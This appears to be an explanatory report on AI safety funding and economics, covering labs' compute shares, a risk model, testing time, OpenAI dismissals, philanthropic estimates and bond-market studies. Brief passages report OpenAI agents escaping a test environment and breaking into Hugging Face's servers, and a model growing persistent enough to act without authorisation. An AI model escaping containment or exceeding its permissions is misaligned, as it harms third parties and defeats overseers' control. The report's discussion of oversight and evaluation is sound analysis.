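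The answer also depends on what a lab calls safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up example of a lab's public report on its computing. In it, 64% goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Counting the classifiers as safety raises the maximum share for safety from 4% to 8%, though they protect a product already on sale and produce no new knowledge.

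A lab under pressure to look responsible could also relabel its work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They accept that this will misclassify some harmless research, because they consider it worse to miss real capabilities work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly on how they use their computing power, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. Without such audits, nobody can properly compare Anthropic's 6% with another lab's figure.

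### Governments and universities

Governments fund many programmes besides the Canadian and German commitments to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropists. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year of research on topics such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

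Adding all this to the philanthropic total would count some money twice. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supports the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences pays for research at universities. Counting a multi-year commitment in a single year can also inflate that year's total. Nvidia's promise is worth only $50 million a year, based on the company's own valuation of its chips.

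### People and papers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on safety, so the estimate misses many independent researchers and academics whose groups don't call their work AI safety. The count is more than a year old, and the field has more money now.

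Few people decide where the philanthropic money goes. Manifund's estimates of staff at 13 funders add up to about 140 full-time workers, more than half of them at Coefficient Giving. Expected grants for 2026 come to about $13 million per worker. These estimates exclude the part-time advisers that some funds also use.

Paper counts cover academics better. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022. It used software to sort papers by topic. A broad definition of safety includes work on subjects such as fairness and robustness, much of which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Paper counts also exclude research that companies leave unpublished, and they give a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough.

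### Why companies spend too little on safety

Much safety research is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and people who don't pay are hard to exclude. If a lab publishes a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models, its rivals can use it for free, and people who never buy an AI product benefit too.

Suppose a $10 million research project lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The project is worth $100 million to the world. But the shareholders of a lab valued at $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so the project is worth at most $5 million to them. A lab that cares only about profit will turn it down, even though its value to the world is ten times its cost.

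Competition makes this worse. If the project also delays a new model and customers worth $20 million go to a rival, the lab's cost rises to $30 million. Society loses much less from the delay, since the customers still get a model from the rival.

Labs have commercial reasons to make their products safe. Customers avoid models that leak data or give dangerous advice, and an accident can lead to lawsuits or new regulation. Some owners and employees also care about people outside the company. So the shortage of safety research is probably worst for rare and very large harms, and for work whose results competitors can easily copy. Philanthropy helps fill the gap, but donors face a weaker version of the same problem, because each can wait for another to pay. Governments can avoid this problem by taxing everyone who benefits.

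### What share would be right?

The public-good argument implies that companies spend too little on safety, but it doesn't establish how much more they should spend. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI. Because this was a fixed amount, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the total grew. If the total doubled every six months, the share would fall to 5% after a year.

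Neither number comes from a cost-benefit calculation. Ideally, a lab would keep moving computing power to safety until the next unit would do as much good elsewhere. The right amount depends on how dangerous the models are and how much safety research reduces that danger.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice for a single lab. The lab initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months it progresses from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Any extra computing power for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses, and Gan compares these options.

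Three equations describe the trade-off:

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

growth of safety knowledge = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is how capable the AI is, K is the lab's total computing, and x and s are the shares of it that go to capability research and safety research. The function φ rises with F because better AI speeds up research. Halving x cuts the speed to 71% of its earlier level. The slower lab finishes only 4.1 months late because computing doubles every six months, which helps it catch up.

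The second equation assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half has diminishing returns. A lab might, for example, learn from models already in use. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% therefore makes knowledge grow only 36% faster.

In the third equation, h is the danger of using an AI model for another month, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Accumulated knowledge, S, reduces both. The mathematical model adds up the danger over the whole period to get the probability of a catastrophe, which it defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

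A regulator tries to make this probability as low as possible without exceeding a limit on the services customers lose or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year. Gan derives four main results:

- Taking computing from capability research gives the lab more time to learn before each new level of danger, but it also spends longer at each level. At the allocation Gan examines, the first effect is stronger, so this reduces danger by 25% more than taking the same amount of computing from customers. The advantage reverses if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed.
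- Slower research also costs customers something, because better models arrive later. So does the computing that capability research no longer needs once the lab reaches the final level. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of the lab's computing, it is cheaper to take computing from them now. Otherwise it is cheaper to slow research.
- As the regulator asks for more safety, capability research should pay for more of it. Each further cut hurts customers more, because they have less computing left.
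- Safety research should take a larger share early on, relative to customers, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows.

The next table shows what happens when customers pay for the extra safety research and give up services worth about two months of the 18.

| Safety's share of computing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
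| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway level of capability | 51.0% |

Gan also applies the model to real labs. If capability research takes more than 64% of a lab's computing, the lab gives up less by taking computing for extra safety research from capability research than from customers, however much computing customers could use later. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If that whole share is treated as capability research, the model implies that Anthropic should slow capability research and leave its customers' share alone. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research alone may be below 64%.

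The probabilities in the table depend heavily on the assumptions. The initial 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, which builds a large benefit from safety work into the model. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues, a similar rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model treats competitors only as a deadline and assumes the regulator can see exactly how the lab uses its computing power.

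The comparison between customers and capability research is less sensitive to the starting chance of catastrophe. The threshold is 63.5% whether that chance is 25% or 75%. However, it changes a lot with other assumptions, such as how quickly customers' benefit from extra computing diminishes.

The 14.8% share for safety is the largest constant share that can be taken from customers' service within the limit Gan chose, and the model doesn't show that it is the right share. With three times the limit, the best constant share taken from customers' service lowers the risk to 40.9%. Somebody still has to decide how much service customers should give up for a lower risk.

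### Low spending does not have to come from hype

Low spending on safety can be a misallocation even when speculation didn't cause it. A company with an accurate share price would still underinvest in safety, because it would ignore most of the harm to outsiders. The $10 million project above is unprofitable for the lab whether or not investors are overexcited about AI.

Some of the imbalance also arises because the two kinds of work need different resources. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, while a safety researcher may need only access to a finished model. If chip prices doubled and labs bought just as many, the ratio of AI spending to safety spending would rise sharply, even if nobody changed jobs and no safety project lost money.

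To blame hype for low spending on safety, one would have to know how much safety would have received without the hype. If safety's share of a lab's budget fell from 6% to 2% during a boom, the cause might be investors' enthusiasm or a technical breakthrough that made larger models more useful. A share that stayed at 2% throughout would give no sign that the boom had made things worse. Hype can also raise spending on safety, since donors who hear that very powerful AI is close have more reason to fund protection against it.

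## Does the boom starve safety work or pay for it?

The AI boom crowds out some safety work by making researchers more expensive and rewarding labs for releasing models sooner. It also pays for more safety work, because labs and donors have more to spend. Money for safety has grown faster than the cost of staff, but experienced people and time for testing are harder to get with money.

### What a fixed grant can buy

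Suppose independent safety organisations have $500 million a year and employ 1,000 people, each costing $300,000 in pay and $200,000 in computing, offices and other expenses. If pay doubles, each person costs $800,000, so the same budget supports only 625 people. Keeping all 1,000 would take $800 million. If pay triples, as it did for some researchers who left EleutherAI for the labs, the budget supports about 455 people, and keeping the full staff would take $1.1 billion.

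Matching the best-paying labs would be far more expensive. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per worker by February 2026. At that rate, $500 million would support about 333 people, not counting salaries.

But safety budgets have grown. Manifund's funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and in the example, tripling pay would require a budget only 2.2 times as large. Higher pay has therefore probably not reduced how much safety work philanthropy can support. It does more damage to employers that cannot raise pay to match. In TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, notes that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled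 to keep staff.

Testing has also become more expensive. Larger tests use more computing power, and models now score so highly on existing tests that evaluators need harder ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) gives the example of EquiStamp, a company asked to build a harder cybersecurity test. To do so responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. The boom explains only part of this cost, because governments such as Russia's and North Korea's bid for the same information.

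### Less time for testing

Competition can lead labs to test less even when they would all prefer to test more. Suppose two labs are about to release similar models into a market worth $10 billion. If they release at the same time, each gets $5 billion. If one skips most of its testing and releases first, it gets $7 billion and the other gets $3 billion. Skipping tests adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the lab $10 billion, or $1 billion on average.

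| Expected profit of lab A, in billions of dollars | Lab B tests for months | Lab B tests for days |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests for months | 5 | 3 |
| Lab A tests for days | 6 | 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn $4 billion each, though each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested properly. If the market were worth only $4 billion, rushing would bring in $0.8 billion and cost $1 billion, so both would test for months.

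A boom can therefore shorten testing by raising the value of being first, but it may also raise the cost of an accident, since a more valuable company has more to lose. If an accident in the $10 billion market cost $25 billion, rushing would gain $2 billion and cost $2.5 billion, and both labs would test properly again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about competition in general. Liability, agreements between companies and the value of reliable products can offset the pressure to rush, so the effect on safety has to be established case by case.

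The best-documented case is OpenAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days with the later o3. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. Better tools might justify some of the reduction, but people involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources.

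In July 2026, some outside evaluators told Axios that they too now had days instead of weeks to test a model. Many share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that a short test makes it easier for the developer to release on time, but leaves evaluators too little time to design robust tests or find out everything the model can do, which makes the results less reliable.

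Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, blames the fact that labs have no obligation to give evaluators access. Because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on good terms with the labs. More money for evaluators would not solve this problem.

There is also evidence that competition does not always override safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so political pressure may have made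 the delay easier to accept. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

Time before release is also an incomplete measure of safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable and misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing, long before release. If so, earlier tests and better containment would help more than a longer test before release.

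### Dismissals and resignations at OpenAI

Several people have left OpenAI after disputes over safety. One was Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

In February 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a ChatGPT "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", according to CNN (2026). The same week, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising strategy.

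David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also resigned. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he argued that AI companies are not careful enough and that OpenAI's rapid launches leave too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

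Six days later, OpenAI confirmed it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers' account is very different, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He considered talking to METR part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers say in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired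 them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three also fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation. Even if the critics are right, these cases aren't enough to tell how much the boom contributed. They all date from the boom years, so there is no quieter period to compare them with, and a company without speculative investors would also want products that sell.

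Investor money could reduce commercial pressure for a while. Without outside funding to cover its losses, OpenAI would need advertising and new products sooner. But investors who pay a high price expect high revenue later, so a boom may delay the pressure to sell and then make it stronger.

### Who has paid for safety so far

The boom contributes most clearly to safety through the labs' own spending. Anthropic may spend more on computing for safety work than the total of all the grants Manifund counted for 2025, and it could not have bought that much computing without customers and investors. Some of this work protects products the lab would not have built without the boom, so not all of it makes the public safer than it would otherwise have been.

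Philanthropy is a weaker example of the boom paying for safety work. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, nearly all of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. According to Manifund's funder bulletin, the big donors other than the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field, and AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly convinced of the risks.

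Those older donors still paid for important work. Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach.

Expectations of future AI wealth may already be increasing what established donors give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger says Coefficient is trying to spend faster, partly because much more funding is on the way. If new donors will soon pay for the best remaining projects, money is more useful now than later. The same expectation could lead other donors to hold back and let the newcomers pay.

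Government funding has also followed attention to AI, including the Canadian and German commitments to LawZero. This is hard to credit to hype alone, because real advances in AI and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach also attract attention.

### Ransohoff's $370 billion

Much more philanthropic money may come from the labs' founders, employees and owners. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made the best-known estimate in May 2026. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three sources:

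- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, this stake is worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, the pledge is worth about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have set aside shares for charity under a programme in which the company matches their donations. Ransohoff puts this at about $60 billion.

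The total is about $370 billion for all causes, not only AI safety. Ransohoff assumes the donors will want to give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors gave 15% a year, annual giving would be closer to $100 billion. Americans currently give about $600 billion a year to charity.

The 10% is the most disputed assumption. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly as saying that the ultra-wealthy usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could find only two major billionaires who consistently gave away 10% or more, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney. In the Asterisk discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich uses a similar base rate of 1% to 1.5%. Berger calls 10% "not a crazy assumption" for these donors, but stresses that the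 real amount could be much higher or lower.

The critics' base rate describes rich people who still own their money, so it fits Anthropic's founders better than the OpenAI Foundation, which is already a nonprofit. Other foundations are a better comparison for the OpenAI Foundation. American law requires private foundations to distribute 5% of their assets a year. They distribute about 7% on average, but 17 of the 40 largest averaged less than 5% over five years, according to Arcot (2026).

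The employees' money is mostly in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold over $300 billion in the United States and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Reich puts the figure at 15% to 20% and warns that, despite this average, some accounts pay out nothing for decades. The funds have no minimum payout, and the firms that manage them earn fees on money that stays invested.

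The table applies past rates of 5% to the foundation, 1.2% to the founders' whole $117 billion, and 20% to the employees.

| Billions of dollars | Assets | Yearly giving at 10% | Yearly giving at past rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 22 | 11 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's employees | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 370 | 37 | 24.4 |

Past behaviour suggests a figure about a third below Ransohoff's, not 90% below it. But this result relies on two generous assumptions, one of which is the size of the employees' funds. PierreChuzeville puts those funds at only $10.9 billion, which would reduce the total at past rates to about $15 billion.

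The other is that the OpenAI Foundation will give 5% a year. Berger notes that the foundation is still technically a public charity, so the 5% rule does not apply yet. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year, less than 0.5% of its stake. Beaty (2026) notes in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that it has also committed $25 billion without a timetable and granted only $7.6 million in 2024. If the foundation kept giving $1 billion a year, the total would be below $5 billion.

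Share prices have risen since May. If the founders' share of Anthropic had not changed, their pledge would be worth about $180 billion at the closing price on the company's first day of trading, double its value six months earlier. That value could also fall quickly, so a charity should not plan its budget around it.

### How much could the field use?

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well, given its people and organisations. Suppose 200 senior researchers can each supervise four junior ones, so the field employs 1,000 people and spends $500 million a year. If one junior researcher in ten becomes senior each year, the number of seniors grows by 80, or 40%. The whole field can then grow by about 40% a year, however much donors offer. If donors offered $5 billion at once, they would have to hold most of it back for later, or it would push up the pay of the same 1,000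 people, as a boom does.

PierreChuzeville built a scenario model to quantify this problem. It starts with assets similar to Ransohoff's and estimates how much donors could sell, how much they would give each year and what share would go to "strict AI safety". It then compares the result with what the field could use responsibly. In the base case, available funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat.

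In 2028, the field can use only $0.92 billion of the available funding. That is 4.2 times what it received in 2025, while the available funding is 31 times the 2025 amount. Unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The first year the field can use all the available funding is 2033, and by 2035 it can use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what is available.

PierreChuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. The 2028 jump comes from the assumption that both Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can turn shares into cash that year. Anthropic has since listed, so some of the money could arrive earlier. The model is also sensitive to how much of Anthropic the founders own. One more percentage point adds about $326 million a year, which is more than the field's entire funding in 2025 by the strict definition.

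In the model, capacity grows by an average of nearly 50% a year from 2028 to 2035, which is optimistic but not absurd. McAleese estimates that the number of people in AI safety grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If capacity grew at that rate from 2028, the field would be able to use all the money by 2034, only a year later than in the model.

The starting capacity is more doubtful. Manifund's funders expected to give about twice the model's $0.92 billion in 2026. Their broader definition of AI safety may explain the difference, but the field may also be able to use more money than the model assumes. Some safety research can use more computing power without many more staff, and donors can pay existing universities to start new programmes. Reich thinks universities could absorb gifts of $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. Asterisk's editor, Clara Collier, is sceptical about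 founding new universities, because the number of new students is falling.

Donors also need people to judge proposals. Reich argues that Silicon Valley donors usually want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and employ few staff, but can normally manage only two of the three. One solution is to give through an organisation such as Coefficient. Berger, who would benefit if donors did so, expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow Coefficient's advice.

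### Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Some critics say warnings about AI are hype. A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors. For example, Fore mentions Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Investors may read this warning to workers as an estimate of how much companies will pay for AI.

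Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula that helps show when such a warning would raise money:

risk-adjusted value = E − λ × σ

In the formula E − λσ for a lab's value, E is the average return an investor expects, σ is how uncertain that return is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a lab has an E of 100 and a σ of 50. A dramatic warning convinces investors that the technology is both more valuable and less predictable, so E rises to 120 and σ to 100. If λ is 0.2, the lab's value rises from 90 to 100. If λ is 0.6, it falls from 70 to 60. The same warning would therefore drive investors away in a cautious market, but Tomei and colleagues argue that λ is low during hype cycles, so the charge is most plausible in a boom.

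The charge that AI labs give warnings to promote themselves does not explain why people with no lab to promote give the same warnings. Coefficient's predecessor was already focusing on AI when Berger, who was sceptical of that focus, joined more than a decade ago. Yoshua Bengio tells researchers to leave the labs. Robinson and Jacob Coxon gave their warnings as they left their jobs, although former employees may still own shares. Warnings can also hurt a lab if they lead to regulation or make customers nervous.

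A lab may gain from exaggerating, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, happened whether or not anyone gained from talking about it. When the speaker has something to sell, claims about incidents and test results deserve more weight than predictions because they are easier to check.

Reich suggests a partial test of whether people really expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years. Those who do have a strong reason to give their money away soon. If Anthropic's newly rich founders and employees leave most of their money in donor-advised funds, they probably don't fully believe their own predictions, or haven't found anything worth funding.

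Even self-serving warnings can help safety work by persuading donors and governments to fund it. The benefit may not last, because people who come to see the warnings as advertising may also ignore later, better-founded ones.

### Could investors reward safety?

Investors can favour a safer lab only if they can tell which lab is safer. Suppose a careful lab has an expected value (E) of 100 with a standard deviation (σ) of 30, and a careless lab has an E of 105 and a σ of 60. An investor who values labs at E − λσ, with a λ of 0.5, values the careful lab at 85 and the careless one at 75. But if the labs disclose nothing and the investor assumes a σ of 45 for both, the investor will prefer the careless lab, at 82.5 against 77.5.

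Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures about how companies develop and use AI. They expect these to work through investors' due diligence, insurance, audits and customers' purchasing rules. Insurers, for example, could charge careless companies more. Owners of commercial buildings have responded to higher premiums by replacing roofs and making other improvements. Cyber insurers similarly reward companies that protect their systems. Some AI providers already promise to cover customers' losses without limit, which suggests customers care about the risk.

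Disclosure is least likely to work during a boom. With a λ of 0.1, even a fully informed investor values the careless lab at 99 and the careful one at 97. Insurance for AI is also hard to price, because insurers can't easily inspect how a model reaches its decisions and because many companies use the same few models. One fault could lead to claims from all those companies at once.

The larger limit of disclosure is that investors only care about their own losses. Disclosure informs them but does not make them pay for harm to other people. Tomei and colleagues accept that markets cannot protect society on their own. Liability rules can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but only up to what it and its insurers can afford. Disclosure is therefore more useful against ordinary failures, such as security breaches, than against the extreme risks that concern many safety researchers.

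### Separating the boom from ordinary underfunding

Safety research is a public good, so labs would underfund it even without a boom. To isolate the boom's effect, researchers would need to compare a lab with a similar one that received less money for reasons unrelated to its technology.

Suppose two labs each have 100 units of computing for research and development, and use 6 for safety. Investors then put much more money into the first lab, only because one of its backers had a good year elsewhere. A year later, the first lab has 300 units and uses 4% for safety, while the second has 200 units and uses 5%. Safety's share fell by two percentage points at the first lab and one at the second, so the extra money explains only one point of the first lab's drop. It also left the first lab with more computing for safety, 12 units compared with 10 at the second.

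The extra money reduced safety's share of computing but increased the amount it received. Which mattered more also depends on how much danger the first lab added with its other 288 units and how much its 12 units of safety work reduced that danger.

A similar comparison for testing time would use models of similar capability that labs released under more and less competitive pressure. GPT-4 and o3 are a poor pair because the technology, the tests and the competition all changed between them. Regular audited disclosures of the kind Lifland proposes would provide the data on safety spending. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 is a start, but a comparison would require figures from at least two labs on at least two dates.

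## What do bond prices say about AI progress?

People may buy AI shares because they expect the technology to produce large profits, or only because they expect to sell to somebody more enthusiastic. Prices of US government bonds, called Treasuries, are better evidence of beliefs about AI itself. A Treasury pays a fixed sum on a fixed date, however well Anthropic or Nvidia does. But if people expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, that should change how much they want to save, and therefore what they will pay for a bond.

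Traders usually quote a bond by its yield, the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. When the price rises, the yield falls. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $30.83 at a yield of 4% and $31.73 at 3.9%, so a drop of ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) raises the price by almost 3%. Ordinary Treasuries have nominal yields, which include compensation for expected inflation. Payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) rise with consumer prices, so their yields are close to the real interest rate, the return after inflation.

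### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post in January 2023 that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which starts from a standard formula:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. This pushes up the interest rate.

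If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ, because people save less for years they may not live to see. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the rate. High real rates could therefore reflect expectations of rapid growth or fear of extinction.

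In January 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. But low rates are compatible with a fair amount of concern about AI. If investors see a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years, a 30-year bond is worth 10% less to them, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 10% chance that AI makes everyone so rich that another $100 is worthless would have the same effect.

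The rule that growth raises rates also has exceptions. When people are unsure how fast the economy will grow, they save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. With σ at 1, the formula accounts for this by subtracting half the variance of growth. If expected growth rose from 1% to 2% but its standard deviation rose from almost zero to 15 percentage points, the real rate would fall slightly. Growth might also leave rates unchanged if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if they keep wanting more money because there are new products to buy. Neither possibility weakens the effect of extinction risk.

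The historical evidence mostly supports Chow and colleagues. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In surveys covering 89 countries, real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth. Earlier research, which often used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. No country in these studies has grown by close to 30% a year, so applying the formula to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

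Long-term yields have since risen, and in May 2026 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed this to inflation fears, changing expectations about the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and borrowing by AI companies. The level of yields is therefore a poor guide to beliefs about AI. Borrowing, for example, can raise yields whatever investors think AI will do, because more bonds compete for the same savings. The Dallas Fed (2026) calculates that, adjusted for maturity, this year's bonds from AI-related firms could add up to about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market as Treasury borrowing does.

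### Yields around 30 model releases

An event study avoids some of this problem by comparing how prices move around dated news with how they move on other days. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses AI model releases as the news. Its latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and December 2025. It includes major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs that most consistently had models near the top of a public ranking.

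Yields fell after a release by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't explain the whole change. Corporate bond yields moved similarly, while share prices showed no clear reaction.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could produce such falls by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. Because one lab's release may prompt another's, they also ran a second test that kept the real release dates but shifted the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

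Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. More than 1,900 people there have forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about the speed of AI progress if the median date moved closer around the release, and as bad news if it moved further away.

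The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Each probability accounts for the number of bond maturities tested.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news releases, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
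| 17 good-news releases, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news releases, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 bad-news releases, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter period and weak for all releases over the longer one. The shifted-yields test leaves out releases after early July 2025 because it needs later data for comparison.

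Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and compared that ranking with the change in yields, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other do not prove that the groups differ. Over the shorter period, the correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, which is strong evidence of a link. Over the longer period, the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance.

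### What changed from the 2025 version

Andrews and Farboodi first released the paper in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes a later 2025 version that covers 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, from five labs including the Chinese company DeepSeek. Long-term yields also fell by more than ten basis points around those dates. Andrews had thought any effect they found might be rising growth expectations, and was very surprised to see yields fall.

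The result held when the sample doubled. Seven of the 30 releases happened after the first version came out, so the pattern is less likely to be a coincidence of the original dates. For 2025 alone, yields still fell around good-news releases, although the estimate is less precise.

The interpretation has changed more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the falls in yields were a sign that investors expected less growth in consumption, or saw less chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance. In the 2026 version, this is one of several possible interpretations, and the data cannot show which is right. The 2026 version also separates good news from bad news, whereas the 2025 paper mainly reported that Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier on average.

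### Early movement and other news

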